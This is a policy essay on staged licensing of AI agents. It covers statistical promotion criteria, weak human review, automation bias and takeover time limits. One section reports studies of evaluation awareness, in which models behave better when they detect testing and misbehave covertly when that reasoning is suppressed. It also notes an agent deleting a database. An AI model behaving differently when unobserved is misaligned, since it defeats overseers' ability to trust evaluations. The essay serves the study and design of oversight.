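Deliberately hard cases should be counted separately from ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average traffic, and that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An authority can't add 500 hard cases to 250 ordinary ones and divide 3 by 750 to bound the failure rate in ordinary use. Hard cases should have their own pass mark, and an agent that misses it should not be promoted, however good its live record.

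Bayesian methods let an authority combine earlier evidence with results from live operation, but the authority must decide how much weight to give the earlier evidence. In the simplest version, it counts the earlier evidence as m clean cases, and the bound after n clean live cases is about 3/(m + n). Suppose an agent has handled 2,000 simulated cases without a serious error, and the authority counts each as a quarter of a real case. Then m is 500, and 250 clean live cases bring the bound down to 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent from the live cases alone. Giving the simulations full weight would lower it to 0.13 per cent.

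The discount largely determines the result of this calculation, and no formula gives its value. The authority should fix it before anyone has seen the results, because otherwise the holder will argue for whatever discount gets its agent promoted.

### How often two humans disagree

The pass mark for an AI's agreement with doctors should be set by comparison with how often doctors agree with each other. To measure this, two doctors should judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. If they agree 92 per cent of the time, an AI that agrees with them 91 per cent of the time is doing about as well as a colleague. To reach a pass mark of 95 per cent, the AI would have to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other.

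Small samples make these comparisons imprecise. If an AI agrees with doctors in 91 per cent of 250 cases, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 94 per cent. Nolla's test, which requires 95 per cent over 100 patients, is even less precise. An AI whose true rate was 90 per cent would pass about 6 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate was 96 per cent would fail about 20 per cent of the time. The test is still useful, but a narrow pass or fail on 100 cases deserves little weight.

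### A formula for promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a complete rule for moving an agent between stages. The agent holds a separate permission for each skill. It begins by observing, then drafts work in isolation, then produces work that a human approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Human authorisation is enough to begin drafting. Every later promotion must satisfy

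Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The formula uses a correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs in a fixed-size window that needed human correction.

- C1 holds if ρ is lower in the latest window than it was three windows earlier.
- C2 holds if the latest ρ is no higher than a set limit.
- Q1 holds if a set share of outputs reaches a quality threshold. It applies only where the organisation has a validated automatic scorer.
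- H_auth equals 1 once a named kind of event, a human's explicit authorisation, is on record.

The system demotes a skill automatically, without human approval, when ρ rises above a separate limit or when the work differs so much from earlier work that the system becomes too uncertain. To regain the higher level, the agent must satisfy the whole formula again and obtain a new authorisation. Demotion should be easier than promotion because a mistaken promotion may do much more harm than a mistaken demotion, which usually wastes some staff time.

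An authority would need to fix some of the details before using them. C1 requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that never needed a correction could never advance. An authority could drop C1 for any agent whose rate is already well below the limit. The formula also gives correcting a clumsy sentence the same weight as correcting a lethal dose. Once an agent acts alone, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so ρ may fall because nobody is checking. Automatic demotion therefore works only if reviewers keep reading a random sample of the agent's work.

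Weber and Taneja leave each organisation to set the limits and the window size. A wider gap between the two limits makes an agent less likely to be demoted by chance. Suppose an agent needs correction 2 per cent of the time and is judged on windows of 100 outputs. If both limits are 2 per cent, chance alone will demote it in about one window in three. If the demotion limit is 5 per cent, this will happen in fewer than one window in 60.

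Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, tested their software on 40 to 60 prompts per trial, with another AI model as judge. The pilot showed that the software could restore the quality of answers after the topic changed. It didn't test whether the promotion rule picks out agents that are safe to promote.

### When the arithmetic stops holding

Every bound so far assumes independent cases. But cases often come in batches that share a drug, a clinic or a day's data, and all copies of an agent share the same faults, so one flaw can affect a whole fleet at once. Statisticians correct for batches by dividing n by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the batch size and r is the correlation between results within a batch. If 1,250 renewals came in batches of 25 with r at only 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 370 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.24 per cent to roughly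 0.8 per cent.

The system must also stay the same while evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence sufficient for confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. If a strict authority restarted the count at every update, an agent that changes monthly would never gather enough cases to prove that a rare error is rare. The Bayesian discount is a compromise that gives the old version's record partial weight, and less weight after a bigger change.

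The mix of cases also matters, which was Thomas's objection about cars. If 240 of Utah's first 250 renewals were for statins and ten were for blood thinners, a record with no serious errors would still be consistent with a serious error rate as high as 26 per cent for blood thinners. Promotion can also change the mix. Patients may bring harder requests once they hear that the service is quick, and fraudsters have more reason to probe an agent that can act alone. An authority should set a minimum number of cases for each dangerous category and hold back promotion in any category that falls short.

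### Behaviour under supervision and without it

The hardest assumption to check is that an agent will behave the same way when people stop watching. Many current models can often tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoting OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

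AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research altered a model's reasoning about its situation. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and fell when they introduced thoughts of being in a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported a similar pattern in a 2025 Anthropic model, which generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. Anthropic suspected that recognising the test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and saw no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. Whatever the reason, a licensing authority would have a problem, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave worse outside them.

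Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. These were models that often reason about how others will judge them. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehavior.

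A staged licence uses real cases, unlike a laboratory test, and this seems to make an agent less likely to think it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation work, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic as a test, but almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. An agent handling real cases may still notice that its actions wait for a human signature, and behave differently once they no longer do.

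The licence can make it harder for the agent to tell when it is being checked. The agent's instructions and tools should look the same at every stage, the approval step should be hidden from it, and reviewers should choose which cases to sample only after it has acted. The holder can also compare how often the agent mentions being in a test during evaluations with how often it does so in live work, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for a new language model. The rates were similar, leaving aside tests that tried to talk the model into breaking its rules.

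*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between two sources of an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, the task and the artificial surroundings. Suspicion caused by the task distorts the comparison with real use less, because a task that looks like a test will look like one in real use too.

None of these checks would catch a model that detected supervision without mentioning it. No number of supervised cases can therefore give a true 95 per cent bound on what such an agent will do unsupervised. The bound applies to supervised behaviour, and the authority has to judge how well it predicts unsupervised behaviour. It should keep the first unsupervised stage small enough that the harm from a wrong judgement would be tolerable.

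### A promotion criterion for a hospital booking agent

A hypothetical hospital agent moves outpatient appointments when a patient or a clinic cancels. A harmful error is a change that would leave a patient waiting past the latest date their doctor set. The hospital's audit shows that booking staff make this error in one in 500 changes (0.2 per cent). In the first stage, a clerk approves every change the agent proposes. In the second, the agent acts alone and clerks review a sample. The agent handles about 120 changes a working day.

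The hospital and the authority agree the criterion before the first case:

- After 1,800 changes, the agent moves up if clerks have found no harmful errors.
- Otherwise it continues to 3,600 changes and moves up if they have found no more than two.
- A third harmful error ends the trial at once. The hospital may try again only with a changed agent, and must show what it changed.
- The agent must also hand over to a person all 200 hard cases written by clinicians who don't work for the supplier, such as a referral that mentions suspected cancer only in its last line.
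- Any change to the model, instructions or tools restarts the count.
- A named manager signs the promotion, and can refuse it even if the agent has passed.

A harmful error counts even if a clerk intercepts it. With a single check, 1,500 changes without a harmful error would have been enough to show a rate below 0.2 per cent. The second check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck, so the first check has to come after more than 1,500 changes. Under this rule, an agent that errs exactly as often as the staff has a 4.5 per cent chance of passing. If the hospital instead applied the ordinary bounds for zero, one and two errors as the cases came in, that agent's chance would be about 9 per cent.

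The ban on simple retries matters for the same reason. With a 4.5 per cent chance of passing each attempt, the same poor agent would have a 37 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Good agents can also fail the live part. One that errs once in 5,000 changes would pass 97 per cent of the time, and one that errs once in 2,000 would pass 76 per cent of the time. An agent twice as reliable as the staff would pass only about 35 per cent of the time. A longer trial would be fairer to it, but clerks would have to spend more weeks checking. The figures also depend on clerks noticing every harmful error. If they notice only 80 per cent, the hospital has tested for a limit of 0.25 per cent.

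After promotion, clerks review 500 randomly chosen changes a month, plus every change for patients with suspected cancer. Three harmful errors in any block of 1,000 random reviews send the agent back to the first stage automatically. An agent that makes one harmful error per 2,000 changes would reach this limit in about 1.4 per cent of blocks, and one that had deteriorated to one per 200 would reach it in 88 per cent. Since each block takes two months to fill, the hospital also demotes the agent at once if any error injures a patient.

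## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

The hospital's clerks can count only the errors they notice, and most organisations that use agents also depend on people to notice errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation. Experiments suggest that people are fairly poor at noticing errors, and that training and experience help less than one would hope.

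### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

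Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If so, and if the sound advice helped both groups equally, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where it appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

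Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 per cent and 46 per cent.

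Both experiments used invented advice with far more errors than a licensed agent should make. The doctors also knew that no patient would suffer, so doctors may take more care in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they caught.

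### Rare errors, thin information and long queues

Even without advice to sway them, reviewers can miss an error because nothing has gone wrong for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a defect in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

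Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore very weak evidence that the work is sound. Time spent was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

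The order of tasks also mattered. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the exact rates mean little. The drop is still worrying because errors were common in this experiment, whereas the hospital's clerks might approve 500 sound changes between one harmful error and the next.

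Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check an agent's work after using it for a long time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to agents an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A clerk who has spent two years only approving the agent's bookings may no longer know which clinics need a longer slot.

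Reviewers sometimes have no real opportunity to catch an agent's error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the agent had asked for approval without making clear what would happen. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

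*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information is harder to detect in an AI's summary of a patient's records than invented information. A doctor may well question a drug the patient never took, but nothing in the summary shows that an allergy has been left out. To catch omissions, reviewers need access to the original records and time to check them.

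Better displays may not make reviewers much better at catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one, a participant trusted the agent's log, which recorded three items going into a shopping cart when only two had. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

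Reviewers also have a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, sets off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to read that output, and longer to check it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that, past some point, asking for more approvals makes the system less safe.

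### Why a 93 per cent approval rate proves little

By default, Claude Code needs a user's permission to run commands or change files. Users accept 93 per cent of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The shift towards automatic approval as users gain experience is large. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

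Anthropic believes that experienced users have moved to live monitoring. It may be right, but the figures don't prove it. The experienced group includes only people who liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may take on harder work that needs more correction. Interruptions also don't always mean that someone has caught a mistake. In 17 per cent of the interruptions Anthropic classified, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

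The 93 per cent approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all ten, plus 60 harmless ones that could be done in a tidier way. A careless reviewer refuses 70 at random and on average stops fewer than one harmful request. Both approve 93 per cent. An authority can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows which requests were harmful. If nearly everything an agent proposes is sound, a good reviewer should approve nearly everything.

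Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent. The evidence on fatigue supports the conclusion for routine coding, but the conclusion is much less convincing for prescriptions. Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release, and that in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

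### When people and AI do worse together

Supervision rests on the idea that a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Combinations beat people working alone by a healthy margin (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI:

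| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each worked alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant.

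In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

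The result held for newer AI when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

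Approving or refusing an agent's action is a decision task, and as agents improve, more of them will outperform their reviewers. An authority may still have reason to keep the reviewers, because these studies measured average performance, whereas a licence exists largely to prevent rare, grave errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance may be worth having to catch those errors.

The results suggest limiting what the reviewer can do. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final choice and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Where an agent is already better than its reviewers, the licence could let a reviewer hold a case for a second opinion but not change the answer. It could also divide the work so that, for example, the agent checks for drug interactions while a nurse telephones the patient. In the 2026 analysis, dividing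 the work was associated with better results, though the studies can't show that it caused them.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, so requiring oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable without making it safe. In his view, the requirement lets an agency adopt software it should have rejected and leaves a low-ranking employee to take the blame when the software goes wrong.

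Utah defended its programme by pointing to the doctors who reviewed every renewal, but it did not show how many of the AI's errors they would catch. Under Europe's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues note, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias. But the doctors in Pakistan still made errors by following AI output, even though they had been taught to question it.

The reply to Green is that some forms of review work, and researchers can find out which. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers probably do well at this task because they can compare the text with what somebody said.

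Design can help with harder tasks as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This modest gain depends on the three models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes, because the doctor sees a green light next to any error they all miss.

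Green would probably accept much of this. In the same paper, Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then submit the plan to public review. A licensing authority can make that evidence a condition of the supervised stage. If no affordable form of review is shown to work, the authority should refuse permission for any task where a missed error could do grave harm, rather than require another signature, which won't help.

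### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Airports do this with X-ray operators, whose screens sometimes show an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. For the hospital's booking agent, someone could copy past cases, alter them so that the proposed date is too late, and mix them into the clerks' queue. If a clerk approves a planted case, the software must stop the change from taking effect. Clerks should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones.

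The detection rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Estimating it precisely takes a fair number of planted errors. A clerk who catches 14 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent, while catching 70 out of 100 narrows the range to between 60 and 78 per cent. Because a clerk who rejected every change would have a perfect detection rate, the authority should also record how often clerks reject correct changes.

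Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions and wrongful refusals, and planting should continue for as long as people review the agent. A queue with two planted errors a day is less monotonous than one without any, so a catch rate measured during a single month of testing would probably overstate the share of errors the clerks catch during the rest of the year. Giving reviewers their results promptly may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent, though practice may explain some of the increase.

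Planting errors tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought of. Blind second review, in which another person judges a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, can reveal other kinds. Utah's second reviews could not do this because they covered only disputed renewals.

Comparing the findings of two blind reviewers also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben review the same batch of cases. Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 28, and 21 appear on both lists. Ana caught 21 of Ben's 28, so her detection rate is about 75 per cent. If her 30 errors are 75 per cent of the total, there were about 40. Together they found 37, which leaves about three that neither saw. This method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so the true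 number missed is likely to be higher.

Workload limits should come from these tests as well. The booking agent proposes 120 changes a day, which take a clerk four hours to review at two minutes each. The hospital could measure how well clerks catch errors at that pace and at twice that pace, and write into the licence the fastest pace at which they still pass. Once the queue is full, the agent has to wait. An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much reviewing it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

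Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skills. To keep in practice, the clerks could book some appointments without the agent every week. These measures cost little relative to the harm of a missed cancer appointment, but they reduce the savings that led the hospital to buy an agent.

Someone independent of the licence holder should write the planted cases, keep the answers and report the results to the authority. The holder's staff can still review cases day to day, as Doctronic's doctors do, because they know the work and are there when a case comes in. But their pay shouldn't depend on how many cases they approve or how fast they work. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted cases, the authority should examine the queue and the information on the screen before it examines the individual reviewer.

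### What a 70 per cent detection rate lets through

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, and one in 200 is a harmful error. Reviewers check every action before it takes effect.

| Situation | Harmful errors proposed | Caught | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch everything | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Reviewers catch 70 per cent | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Reviewers catch 90 per cent | 50 | 45 | 5 |
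| Agent errs half as often, but reviewers catch only 40 per cent | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| No prior review | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, 15 people a month still suffer an error that the licence is supposed to prevent. Raising detection to 90 per cent would cut that to five, the same effect as making the agent three times as reliable. The fourth row shows that a better agent may not reduce harm. If the agent errs half as often, but reviewers relax as a result and catch only 40 per cent of its errors, 15 people a month are still harmed.

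Missed errors also distort the decision to promote. The authority sees 35 errors a month and may expect about 35 to take effect if it ends prior review. The real number would be 50, more than three times the 15 that get through now. If someone has measured the detection rate, the authority can estimate the true number by dividing the number of errors caught by that rate.

The same correction applies to a clean record. If reviewers catch only 70 per cent of errors, the bound after 250 clean renewals rises from 1.2 per cent to 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 per cent. The chance that reviewing a 10 per cent sample catches none of a month's ten harmful errors also rises, from 35 per cent to 48 per cent.

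The booking trial could make up for the same weakness by running longer. To keep its limit of one harmful error in 500, the hospital would have to move its first check from 1,800 changes to about 2,570, and its second from 3,600 to about 5,140. The first check would come after about 21 working days instead of 15. The extra days would correct the hospital's estimate but would not help patients whose appointments the clerks had wrongly let the agent move.

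## When the human overseer cannot act in time

The hospital's clerks could take two minutes over each change because nothing happened until they approved it. Someone who monitors an agent live has only as much time as events allow, which may be too little for any human to act. An authority that relies on live monitoring should first check that a person could intervene in time.

### The time condition

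A person can prevent a harm only if the time T from the first warning to irreversible harm is longer than the time the person needs to respond:

T > t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(transmit)

The warning may be an alarm or something visible, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the machine takes time to respond, T ends at the last moment when a command would still work. Transmission takes almost no time for a driver with a foot near the brake, but a remote supervisor loses time while the camera picture travels to them and again while their command travels back.

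The condition leads to very different results for a car, a prescription and a software agent. The figures below are illustrative, except the nine-second figure, which comes from the PocketOS deletion described later.

| | Car whose driver is holding a phone | Prescription renewal | Agent deleting a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available (T) | 5 seconds | 8 hours | 9 seconds at most |
| Notice | 1 second | 7 hours | 2 seconds |
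| Understand and decide | 2.3 seconds | 10 minutes | Several minutes |
| Act and transmit | 1 second | 10 minutes | 1 second |
| Result | In time, by 0.7 seconds | In time, by 40 minutes | Too late |

The car is travelling at 100 km/h and warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a crashed vehicle. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 55 metres to stop. At 100 km/h it covers that distance in two seconds, so the driver must start braking within five seconds of the warning.

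In the second case, an agent sends a wrong renewal to the pharmacy at 9 a.m., and the patient will collect the pills at 5 p.m. A doctor opens the day's renewals at 4 p.m. and phones the pharmacy 20 minutes later. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the doctor to look. If the doctor opened the list at 6 p.m., the patient would already have the pills. A licence that relies on retrospective review to prevent harm should therefore set a deadline for each review.

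In the third case, the overseer cannot adequately check the agent's command in the nine seconds available. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 36 words in that time. That might be enough to read the command, but not to find out whether the storage it names holds test data or a company's live records. More staff or better training wouldn't help, because finding out would take minutes longer than the overseer has.

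### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have measured these response times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves on some roads but can ask the driver to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button to take control, measured from the request or from the event that called for a response.

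The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary more than these group averages do, though later papers sometimes quote the range as if it covered 520 individual takeovers. The longest time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency.

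Where studies compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues found these differences:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
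| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, and it is much larger than the effect of looking at something with both hands free. A driver holding a phone has to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel, which can take longer than understanding the warning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers shouldn't use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

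These averages probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice alone made them about a second faster. Only five studies used real cars. Some drivers never responded, and the averages exclude them. A person supervising a reliable agent may go months before facing a real emergency.

### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

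Zhang and colleagues point out that outliers in takeover time determine the risk of collision. If one driver takes twelve seconds to respond and hits something, another driver's two-second response doesn't make up for it. Takeover times are also skewed, since they can't fall below zero but a few are very long.

If individual drivers' times had the same average as the pooled studies (2.72 seconds) and the same standard deviation as the group averages (1.45 seconds), the share who miss a deadline would depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. A log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow times, fitted the group averages better than a symmetrical bell curve.

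| Time allowed | Drivers too slow, bell curve | Drivers too slow, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 in 17 | 1 in 14 |
| 7 seconds | 1 in 630 | 1 in 62 |
| 10 seconds | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 460 |

With 100,000 requests a year and ten seconds allowed for each, the bell curve predicts almost no late responses, while the log-normal curve predicts about 220 a year. An authority that knows only the mean and standard deviation can't tell which to expect. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because individuals vary more than group averages and neither curve accounts for a driver who has fallen asleep.

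Drivers also need time after they have taken control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h and warned them seven seconds before they would reach a collision blocking their lane. Drivers did best, and felt safest, when they had about five or six seconds left after starting to steer or brake. In heavier traffic, they braked harder and were less satisfied with their performance. If a driver needs five seconds for the manoeuvre, a ten-second warning leaves five for taking over, and on the log-normal assumption one driver in 14 would take over too late.

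Drivers given much more notice may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended notice ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. It proposes predicting how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation and adding a margin. That is sensible if the prediction is good, but the unusually slow drivers, who are the most important to identify, are also the hardest to predict.

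Testing the holder's own supervisors would give better evidence for a licence. The holder could issue unannounced requests during ordinary shifts, in a simulator or where a late response would be harmless, and count every failure to respond as a miss. If there were no misses in 300 requests, the miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent, by the rule of three.

### The ten-second rule in UN Regulation 157

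*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already sets how much notice drivers should normally get. It covers the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must start a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The warning must become more insistent within the first four seconds.

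Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, but the driver isn't guaranteed that long before every danger. For events the car can predict, such as the end of the permitted road, it must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop by itself if the driver did nothing. For unexpected events, it makes the request when it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, and after a severe fault it may begin to stop at once.

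The regulation has to work this way at high speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment adopted in 2022 that raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on Uber's 2018 test car reached 180 metres, which is five seconds' travel at that speed. A car with similar sensors could not give ten seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h, whatever the rules required.

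According to UNECE, the regulation also requires the car to automatically suspend whatever else the driver is doing on its built-in screens when it signals the driver to take over. This does not stop a film playing on the driver's phone, even though handheld devices are the distraction that slows people most.

Some cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which one car asked its driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. Even the quickest group in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, at 0.69 seconds, would have been too late. A licence shouldn't count such a request as supervision, because it leaves the driver too little time to take control.

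### The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the timeline of the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

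| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman; the system classed her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
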